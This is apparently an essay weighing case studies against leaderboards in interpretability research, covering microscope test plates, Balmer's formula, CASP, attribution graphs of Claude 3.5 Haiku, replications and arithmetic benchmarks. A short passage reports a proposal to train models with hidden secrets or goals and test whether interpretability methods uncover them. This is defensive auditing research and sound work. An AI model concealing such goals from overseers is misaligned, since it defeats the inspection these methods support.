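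The tests also did not explain their own results. Abbott saw that immersion lenses won, but denied that success on the plates depended on the angle at which light enters the lens. In 1873 the physicist Ernst Abbe showed that this angle is crucial. If λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the numerical aperture, which increases with the width of the cone of light a lens can gather, the closest lines it can separate are a distance

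$$d = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\text{NA}}$$

apart. A dry lens cannot have a numerical aperture above 1. With blue-green light of 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre, it can therefore separate lines no closer than 0.25 thousandths, or about 101,600 to the inch, which is not enough for Nobert's 19th band. With water in place of air, the aperture can reach about 1.2, and the limit rises to about 122,000 lines to the inch. Nobert's last plate went down to 0.11 thousandths of a millimetre, which no microscope could resolve with visible light. An observer who failed on it could not have learned from the plate whether to blame the lens or the light.

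Contemporaries complained that the tests had become an end in themselves. In 1857 a reviewer of William Carpenter's handbook on the microscope praised him for correcting people who had competed to "excel in the resolution of these tests". The reviewer wrote that a microscope needs other qualities too, and that "in gaining the one you may sacrifice others of equal worth". By 1869 a naturalist was referring to "diatomaniacal studies", and Smith admitted that people regarded a diatom enthusiast as "nothing better than a trifler in science", although he thought this unfair. The plates and slides also had uses that had little to do with ranking. *Test Objects in Victorian Microscopy*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how people used them to train beginners and entertain guests at soirées, and how the objects started arguments about the limits of the microscope.

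Still, microscopists ranked lenses, not discoveries. Nobody gave Schwann's theory a score, and a lens that separated the 15th band could not have shown whether he was right. Other people could use the lens's performance to decide how far to trust the fine detail in an observation made with it, but they then had to judge the observation on its own evidence, as Skey did with the blood and muscle. The closest equivalent in interpretability is to test a circuit-finding method on a network with a planted circuit before relying on what it finds elsewhere. The history of the microscope supports doing that early, since Goring published his list 11 years before Schleiden's paper, but it doesn't support judging a finding by the rank of the method behind it.

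### Spectral lines before Bohr

Olah and Jermyn's second example is the spectrum of a chemical element, the set of bright lines that appears when a prism spreads out the light from its hot gas. They say it became quantitative only with Bohr's work in 1913, but physicists had been measuring the lines long before. In 1868 Anders Ångström published the wavelengths of about a thousand lines in the Sun's spectrum, in units of a ten-millionth of a millimetre, now called angstroms.

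Four of the lines that Ångström had measured belong to hydrogen. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that a single formula fits all four:

$$\lambda = 3645.6 \times \frac{m^2}{m^2 - 4}$$

Here λ is the wavelength in ångströms and *m* is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For *m* = 3 the fraction is 9/5, which gives 6562.08.

| *m* | Balmer's formula | Ångström's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6562.08 | 6562.10 |
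| 4 | 4860.80 | 4860.74 |
| 5 | 4340.0 | 4340.1 |
| 6 | 4101.3 | 4101.2 |

The largest difference is about one part in 40,000. Balmer also calculated a fifth line, for *m* = 7, and then learned from a colleague that astronomers had already found it in starlight.

Balmer did not know why his formula worked. Bohr derived its constant from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, and later said that everything became clear to him when he saw the formula. If the measurements had been much cruder, Balmer would not have found it, because many other formulas would have fitted them just as well.

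Olah and Jermyn can still say that the numbers meant little until Bohr. Bohr recalled that physicists had regarded spectra like the colours on a butterfly's wing, as beautiful and regular but not something that would lead to anything fundamental. But the work was already quantitative. The example does not help advocates of leaderboards much either, because Ångström measured an object and nobody was ranking methods. It suggests that a young field should record precise numbers even when nobody can interpret them, which it can do without a leaderboard.

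### Protein structures and hidden answers

Biology eventually acquired a scored contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has taken place every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and entrants try to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. The organisers ask for proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results.

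The best-known score is the global distance test:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Each *P* is the percentage of amino acids that lie within that many ångströms of their true position, after the assessors align the predicted and true shapes as closely as possible. If a prediction places 50% within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all within 8, it scores 77.5. For about a decade before 2016, scores on the hardest proteins hardly improved. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did much better than its rivals in 2018, and in 2020 its successor had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experiment.

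CASP is a strong example for advocates of leaderboards because it made a breakthrough obvious even to people who had not expected one. But the contest first needed an agreed target and a supply of answers that the entrants had not seen. John Kendrew and his colleagues published the first three-dimensional structure of a protein in 1958, and in the early 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can return to its original shape by itself. This gave biologists good reason to think that the order of the amino acids determines the shape, and so that there was a right answer to predict. The unseen answers came from laboratories that worked out structures one at a time, and CASP began 36 years after Kendrew's structure was published.

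A critic can fairly say that decades of case studies made the contest possible. Case studies in interpretability could in principle supply answers for a leaderboard too, but they are not yet reliable enough. When Haklay and colleagues used published circuit analyses as an answer key, at least one of the answers was doubtful. Crystallographers could check a proposed structure against the pattern of X-rays that the protein scattered, and they agreed on what a structure was, while interpretability researchers do not agree on what a feature or circuit is.

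CASP also scored only the final shape. A team could win without explaining how a protein folds, and AlphaFold's success left much of that question open. This was not a flaw in CASP or the speech contests, because their organisers wanted accurate results, whereas interpretability researchers want the explanation itself.

### Where networks differ from organisms

Researchers can examine and alter a neural network in ways that no biologist could with a living organism, though critics compare the two. They can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, and rerun the network on the same input with everything else unchanged. Skey, by contrast, had to pull muscle fibres apart with forceps and worry that he had damaged them.

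Interpretability researchers can read a network's raw numbers without the distortion that blurred lenses caused for early microscopists. Distortion enters later, when a tool such as a sparse autoencoder turns those numbers into features, so a neat pattern in a replacement model could be an artifact, like the globules Milne-Edwards saw in animal tissue. Researchers can check for this much more directly than he could, by intervening on the original network.

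This access also lets organisers produce hidden answers quickly. CASP's organisers must wait for a laboratory to finish months of work, whereas a new intervention on a network may take seconds to run, and nobody knows the result beforehand. A contest in predicting such results would never run out of new questions. But interpretability lacks the agreed target that CASP has, because a team could predict an intervention's result correctly and still disagree with its rivals about what a good explanation is.

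Microscopists were better off in another respect, because the same optics apply to lines on glass and to tissue. A lens that separates fine lines will also separate fine details in a specimen, provided the specimen is thin and has enough contrast. Abbe's formula uses the wavelength and the aperture, and it applies whether or not the object is alive. No comparable theory connects networks with planted circuits to networks that learned their own, so an interpretability method's good score on planted circuits is much weaker evidence about how it will do on learned ones than resolving a Nobert band was about how a lens would do on muscle.

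Cells also turned out to exist in both plants and animals, so one concept could reorganise the whole of biology. Olah and colleagues asked whether studying cells in general would have made sense if every species had cells with completely different parts. They suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but admitted in 2020 that their evidence was anecdotal. If they are wrong, a case study of one model will teach us little about others. A leaderboard would have the same problem, because a method that ranked first on today's networks might do badly on the next ones.

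## How attribution-graph case studies are made, and whether they catch their own errors

Early microscopists made discoveries without ranking their methods, but skilled observers also agreed for years that they saw globules that were not there. The case for putting off leaderboards therefore depends on whether today's researchers can find the mistakes in their own case studies. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues are a good test, because the researchers explain their method and its failures in detail, and other groups have since rebuilt the method.

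### From a prompt to a graph

One example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Haiku might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. The answer is "Austin" either way, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which happened.

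Each layer of Haiku has attention heads and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each word. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the blocks of neurons. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts a block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues write this as

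$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here *x* is the activity that enters layer ℓ, *a* lists the strengths of the features there, and *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction of the block's output. The matrices *W* hold the learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Training brings the prediction closer to the real output, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active at each word or word-piece.

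The researchers then replace the neurons with these features to get the replacement model. It is only approximate, and its errors build up from layer to layer, so they make a corrected copy for each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between the transcoder's prediction and the real output of each block. They also keep Haiku's original attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others. The copy then gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this match, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

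Fixing the attention patterns also makes the direct influence of one feature on another simple to calculate. If a source feature *s* has strength *a* and the weight from *s* to a target feature *t* is *w*, the connection between them in the attribution graph is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a Dallas feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a Texas feature is 0.5, it adds 1 to the Texas feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, and it determines whether the feature becomes active.

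Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The researchers prune it to the parts that most affect the output. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

People then label and group the features by hand, putting together those that seem to play the same role. One Texas feature, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. The legal side doesn't matter for this prompt, so the researchers grouped it with the other Texas features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automated method covered everything they needed. They didn't measure how sensible their groups are and left that for readers to judge.

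In the finished diagram for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. Both routes lead to features that favour saying "Austin". Other connections run directly from Dallas to Austin. The diagram therefore suggests that Haiku uses the two-step route through Texas and the direct shortcut at the same time.

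### Intervening on Haiku

The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with words that were not names of capitals.

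To swap Texas for another state, they then repeated the analysis on a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The exchange is much better evidence than the suppression alone. Damaging a network can spoil its answer for many reasons, but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers chose. If Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas, the exchange should have failed. The exchange also worked with other places, although the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state. The result doesn't show how much Haiku normally depends on the two-step route, because the shortcut is also present.

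Some of the other checks are easier to pass than they look. During an intervention, the researchers hold the output of the neuron blocks fixed up to a chosen layer, so the change has no knock-on effects before that point. A direct connection within that range is certain to pass, because the researchers calculate the connection and the effect from the same weights. In the example with made-up numbers, changing the Dallas feature's strength from 2 to −2 has to lower the Texas feature's input by 2, however Haiku works. Ameisen and colleagues say this first effect comes "for free". The real test is whether the later effects follow, especially the effect on the output. The output "Sacramento" was therefore not automatic, though the weakening of the Texas features may partly have been.

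The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran the tests. They typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the layer with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well beyond their usual strengths to change the answer. But they fixed their labels and groups before measuring any results, so they could not redraw the diagram to fit them.

### When the researchers guessed wrong

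Another case shows more directly that the method can help researchers discover their own mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because language models produce one word at a time, the researchers expected Haiku to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining to select "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

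They traced the graph back from "rabbit" and found something else. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers called this planning and tested it in several ways:

- They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead, and changed the earlier words to lead up to it.
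- They tried to steer Haiku towards "green" at different points in the text. This worked only at the line break.
- They took a random sample of 25 other poems and activated the features for "rabbit" or "green". Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

The graph contradicted the first hypothesis, and the new one was then put through several tests it could have failed. Neither step required a ranking. The random sample is particularly useful because it gives a success rate, which a few hand-picked poems could not.

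But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They suggest that Haiku may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack features for some planned words. The evidence therefore supports the claim that Haiku sometimes plans its rhymes, but doesn't show how often.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, which the researchers call "undoubtedly a biased sample". This selection does little to weaken the Sacramento result, which would be hard to get by luck even after many attempts. It matters much more for any general account of Haiku, because the other three quarters may involve kinds of mechanisms that the method can't detect.

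Some of these blind spots are known. The researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, so their graphs don't explain why one word attends to another. When they asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the text following that option, but didn't show how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues later searched by hand and found features that mark correct options, and interventions showed that these were crucial.

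Error nodes cause a different problem. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Nobody can interpret error nodes or trace them further back, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

The features may also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features from larger transcoders tended to be even narrower. A label such as "say *during*" can therefore make a feature sound more general than it is. On addition problems, the researchers could check a feature on every possible input, and they found that they had made many labelling mistakes when they relied on sample passages alone.

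A graph full of error nodes has obviously failed, but a clear graph of a mechanism that Haiku doesn't use would be much harder to recognise as wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could reproduce Haiku's activity perfectly on ordinary text and still compute it differently. They found a possible example with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly strengthening one another. The cross-layer transcoder merges such repeated steps into single features, so its graph omits this exchange. If the network really does strengthen these features repeatedly, the tidier cross-layer graph is wrong. They noticed this possible error by comparing the two tools on the same prompt.

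Interventions are the main protection against a clear but false graph, though researchers run them only on the paths they choose to study. If their method found nothing dangerous in a model, Lindsey and colleagues would treat that as only a very modest reason to think the model safe.

### Scores inside exploratory work

Ameisen and colleagues compared designs for their replacement model and also tested whether strong connections in a graph correspond to strong effects in the network. On 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in the graph and recorded how the features downstream changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two put the features in the same order.

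They also disturbed the original network and the corrected copy in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). But the discrepancies grew over the following layers, and the sizes of the changes eventually differed enormously. The researchers admit that this seems at odds with the success of their interventions in individual cases, and they suspect several factors are involved. The measurements at least show that a few successful interventions don't guarantee that the whole graph is accurate.

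In the same measurements, larger transcoders reproduced the network's activity better, and their features scored higher on two automated tests of interpretability. But the largest were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a disturbance's effects and considerably worse at predicting the size of those effects. A leaderboard based on reconstruction and interpretability would have ranked the largest transcoder first despite its worse predictions.

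Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts to compare graphs made with cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders, and ordinary neurons. One of their measures, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. For one prompt about telephone interviews, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. The researchers don't treat such metrics as "fundamental quantities to be optimized", but found them useful for tracking improvements and for spotting prompts on which the method does badly.

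This is effectively a fixed suite without a public ranking, and the team relied on it to choose the tool behind its case studies. Someone who accepts those case studies can't easily hold the strong version of the objection, that fixed suites do harm now.

### What other groups found

If a result depends on one team's software or judgement, other teams should have trouble repeating it. Later in 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind described how several groups had rebuilt the method for small open models. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website.

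One group gave a version of the Dallas prompt to Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. The resulting graph also led from Texas features to features for saying "Austin", alongside shortcuts from Dallas, so the pattern is not unique to Haiku or to Anthropic's code. But the confirmation is not fully independent, because some of the original researchers took part and everyone used essentially the same method. If transcoders tend to create a certain kind of false pattern, that pattern could appear in every replication.

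The method also produced new findings. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller, who also led the work on *MIB*, studied how Llama-3.2 1B processes ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The file could be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause, as in "the file was discarded". They found features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence, and could change how the model continued by intervening on them.

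A more demanding test is to study a behaviour already explained by other methods. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna and two colleagues found neurons that work together to suppress years before the starting year and favour years after it.

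Goodfire's researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and examined those with the most influence on the answer. Many were clearly relevant, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the overall picture was less tidy:

- One of the most influential features favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It would favour 62 even after 1790.
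- Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711.
- A third, which ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.
- A fourth favoured even numbers after odd ones. It was also active in the middle of phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general.

Some features seemed to have one role based on the text that activated them and another based on their measured effect on the answer. Goodfire could not confidently explain the mismatch. Its researchers had picked the features from a single prompt, and they think combining many prompts might remove distractions and give a circuit more like the earlier one.

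The replication therefore found a discrepancy but did not show which account was right. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the transcoder probably broke one general mechanism into many special cases, since its training rewards sparse features. But the earlier study combined results from many prompts, so it could have averaged away real special cases. Using the 2023 account as an answer key would have counted every difference as Goodfire's mistake.

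Separate research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix, but the graphs did not recover this structure. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. They also stress that a graph records only one run, so it can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not directly how the model stores facts about cities. The rhyming features were messy too. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine a dedicated feature with others for words that end in "-nt", "-en" or "-es", and nobody yet knows whether models really work this way or whether the pattern comes from splitting features too finely.

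The groups scored their tools along the way, again on 260 prompts. In one experiment, they gave a GPT-2 transcoder extra training to make the replacement model's output more like the original's. The measured difference between the outputs fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, so they did not pursue the idea. They might well have adopted it if they had measured only the difference in outputs.

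### How earlier errors came to light

Attribution graphs are too new to have much of a record, so it helps to look at how people discovered older mistakes.

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. A map that explains what the network has learned should then change completely, but some methods produced maps that looked much the same as before. This control exposed an error that people would have missed if they had scored the maps by how convincing they looked.

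In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied a similar control to sparse autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features seemed about as interpretable as those from trained models, perhaps because some of the structure in the text survives its passage through a random network, much as the details of a photograph survive in a saliency map. A feature with a clear label is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, although some features from trained models may still be meaningful. Automated interpretability scores were also similar for the random and trained models, so a leaderboard based on those scores would have rated the two about the same.

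Lan and colleagues recommend this control and also suggest scrambling the labels or shuffling the weights. Such checks would be just as useful for attribution graphs. They take few resources compared with most interpretability research, and one researcher can run them without waiting for the field to agree on anything.

The microprocessor study by Jonas and Kording relied instead on a known answer, since engineers already understood the chip. It needed only that one chip and no ranking of methods. It is limited as a guide because a chip designed by engineers may be quite unlike a brain or a trained network.

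The two contradictory studies that Lan and colleagues cite are harder to classify. Both were about small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things, such as adding hours on a clock or doing one rearrangement of objects after another. A third study reconciled them with a framework that included what was right in both.

A better concept resolved that conflict, as critics of leaderboards would predict. But advocates can also use the example. If both teams had run the same tests on the same networks, they might have discovered much sooner that they disagreed about the networks and not just about the experiments. Somebody would still have had to think of the concept that resolved the disagreement.

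### 3,575 papers about genomes

These examples could be exceptions. Nobody seems to have counted how often mechanistic interpretability researchers who work without shared scores check their own work at all, but there is a large survey of a neighbouring field. Biologists train neural networks to predict, for example, where proteins attach to DNA, and then use interpretability methods to find which parts of the DNA mattered. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025.

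They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half evaluated the results by visual inspection, and only 2.81% tested them in a laboratory. Most papers presented one to three successes and typically did not mention whether other cases had been examined or whether any had failed. They used a language model to extract this information from the papers. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time.

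Zhou and colleagues then tested what such habits could hide. They chose five DNA-binding proteins, trained three models to predict the binding, and applied five interpretability methods to each model. Databases list where these proteins attach, so they had more than 88,000 DNA sequences with known binding sites.

The methods often disagreed. The average rank correlation between two methods' importance scores never exceeded 0.373, and for one pair it was slightly below zero. The best-matched pair shared about 13 of their 20 most important positions, an overlap of 0.494 (the number of positions both methods chose divided by the number either chose).

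They scored each explanation from 0, if it missed the binding site completely, to 1, if it matched it exactly. These are the results for one of the three models:

| Protein | Why the researchers chose it | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear binding site | Above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Also meant to be easy | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Very short binding site | 0.2 to 0.4, with one method near 0 |
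| SP1, TBP | The surrounding DNA offers misleading cues | Near 0 for every method |

The researchers could find individual examples that looked excellent even for the hardest proteins, so readers would have learned almost nothing about a method's reliability from a paper with three successes.

If the model relies on some cue in the DNA other than the binding site, an explanation that highlights that cue is right about the model but wrong about the biology. Zhou and colleagues therefore also masked the positions that each method ranked highest and checked whether the model's prediction changed. For SP1 and TBP it hardly changed, so the explanations had also failed to identify what the model was using.

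This is the strongest case here for scored comparison, because the researchers exposed the failures with what was effectively a fixed suite. The useful information was how badly every method did against a known answer. Ranking the methods would have added little and could have misled people. One of the five must come first on SP1, but a biologist who adopted it would still have a method that almost never finds the binding site.

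The survey is also only indirect evidence about attribution graphs. Most of its papers use interpretability methods as tools for biology, and many of those methods just mark the important parts of an input. Lindsey and colleagues disclose their success rate, discuss their failures and intervene on the network, so their work is considerably more careful than the typical paper in the survey. But they chose which successes to highlight, and readers can't calculate from those examples how often a clear graph turns out to be wrong.

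### Predictions that could fail

If controls and known answers catch most of the errors, researchers could require them without setting up a leaderboard. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose three standards for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated runs and slightly different inputs lead to the same mechanism. It should also be predictive, so that researchers can use it to say in advance what a model will do in new conditions.

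They illustrate the difference with a neuron in an imagined translation model. In the training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active whenever the text mentions a doctor, so a researcher might conclude that it represents the profession, but it might equally represent being male. Both interpretations are falsifiable, yet both fit all of the training data. They make different predictions only about new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

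Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict by way of concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, read as a sign of what matters | No | No | No |
| Probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept in a network's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

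No family meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because their features depend on the training data. In one study that Lee and colleagues cite, a feature for refusing requests that was found in conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Five of the twelve grades are "maybe", so the table is more useful as a list of missing evidence than as a ranking.

The Dallas case does fairly well by Lee and colleagues' standards, though they do not grade attribution graphs themselves. It was falsifiable, because swapping one state for another could have failed. Another group found a similar route in Gemma, which counts towards reproducibility. The evidence on prediction is weaker. The swap worked for several places, but a stronger test would use a large random sample of cities, record what each graph predicts, and then report every result. For laboratory tests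 in genomics, Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend choosing cases across the whole range of scores and registering them beforehand.

In a part of the report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, Jack Lindsey and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggest another test of prediction. Researchers could train models to have secrets, from a single word to a complex goal, and see whether interpretability methods can uncover them. The people who trained the model would know the right answer, which researchers usually lack, though planted secrets may be easier to find than whatever a model has learned by itself. Lindsey and Nanda warn that benchmarks can mislead, but they ask whether such exercises could become one.

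Controls and predictions can show that a particular finding is wrong, but they don't show which of two methods makes fewer mistakes. Comparing them requires testing both on the same cases and counting the failures. If one team tested its graphs on a random sample of prompts, it would have a success rate, and a second team could use the same prompts. Those prompts would then be a fixed test suite, even if nobody published a ranking.

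## Whether a fixed test can register a new concept: two-digit addition

To count how often an interpretability method fails, researchers must first define success, which often means naming in advance what the method should find. Critics of early leaderboards distrust this step because a network may rely on a concept that the test's designers never considered. Two-digit addition is a good case for checking whether the critics are right, since *MIB* includes a scored test on it and several other groups have investigated how language models do it.

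### The search for a carried one

Children learn to add 17 and 25 in columns. They add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2, and carry the 1 over to the tens. The organisers of MIB suppose that language models do something similar, and so must store somewhere whether there is a one to carry. If the two numbers have tens digits *x*₁₀ and *y*₁₀ and last digits *x*₁ and *y*₁, their hypothesis is

$$\text{answer} = 10\,(x_{10} + y_{10} + c) + (x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10$$

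where *c*, the carry variable, is 1 if *x*₁ + *y*₁ is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. "Mod 10" means that only the last digit of the sum is kept.

Entrants submit the part of the network's activity that they think holds *c*. To test it, the evaluator runs the network on another problem, such as 30 + 47, copies that part of the activity, and inserts it while the network works on 17 + 25. Because 30 + 47 has no carry, the swap should change *c* from 1 to 0 and nothing else. The network should then answer 10 × (1 + 2 + 0) + 2, which is 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

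Mueller and colleagues tried five methods on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. These are the averages across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the evaluator swaps | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All of the activity at that point | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Chosen SAE features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Chosen principal components (directions in which the activity varies most) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
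| Chosen neurons | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Directions found by DAS, the supervised method | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

They consider the Gemma results no better than chance and see only "faint signs of success" in Llama, although Llama answers 96% of the addition questions correctly. They suspect the results differ because Llama processes a number such as 25 as a single token, while Gemma processes it digit by digit.

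### What the 65% was probably measuring

Even Llama's best score may have little to do with carrying. Half of the test pairs are random, and the organisers designed the other half so that the carry differs but much else stays the same. One designed pair is 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first problem should change its answer to 82, which is also the answer to the second problem. A method that copied the tens digit of the second answer would therefore pass without having found the carry. The same method would fail on the random pair 17 + 25 = 42 and 30 + 47 = 77, because copying the tens digit would give 72 instead of 32.

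When Mueller and colleagues checked the two kinds of pair separately, they found that the apparent signal in Llama came from the designed pairs. On the random pairs they saw "a total failure". They concluded that the methods had probably found the tens digit of the answer. A method that copied every digit of the other answer except the last would pass all the designed pairs and fewer than a tenth of the random ones. Its total would be slightly above 50%, so a score of 65% is not much better.

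The organisers say these models may have no carry variable, or may have one in a form that methods like DAS can't detect, because DAS looks only for linear directions in the network's activity. The second possibility would be hard to rule out, and they hope later entrants with more flexible methods will have more success.

So the suite let its designers find evidence against their own hypothesis, which is more than critics might expect of a benchmark. But the leaderboard can record that result only as a low score for every method. An entrant who submitted the tens digit, which the organisers think is in the model, would get no credit. The circuit leaderboard wouldn't credit it either, because its best methods reproduce Llama's arithmetic almost perfectly without any claim about what the circuit calculates.

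### Three accounts without a carry

The organisers had a different account of how language models do arithmetic available to them. Nikankin, Reusch and two colleagues, all of whom later worked on MIB, had published it in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) six months before the benchmark appeared. They studied Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct answers in Llama-3 8B.

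Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. On the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each raise it slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a single algorithm. They identified the types of rule by looking at plots of individual neurons, then used a program to match neurons to types. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, though a neuron only had to overlap with a rule by more than 60% to count.

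Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They recorded GPT-J's activity for every number from 0 to 360 and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a part that grows steadily. They proposed that the activity for a number *a* is approximately

$$h_a \approx C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

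where the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the data. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, and the first term stretches the circles out along a line, so the whole shape is a kind of helix.

On this account, a model adds by moving around the circles like the hand of a clock. To add 17 and 25 on a circle with ten positions, it moves 7 steps and then 5 more, ending at 2. On a circle with a hundred positions, it moves 17 steps and then 25 more, ending at 42. The model doesn't need to carry, because the larger circle gives the tens digit directly. But the larger circle is easier to misread, since neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the smaller one. A model that used both could get the approximate size from the larger circle and the exact last digit from the smaller one.

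Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They found similar representations in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1 8B, though the evidence that Llama relies on the helix for the sum was weaker. They also acknowledge that the clock method may be only one of several that a model uses together.

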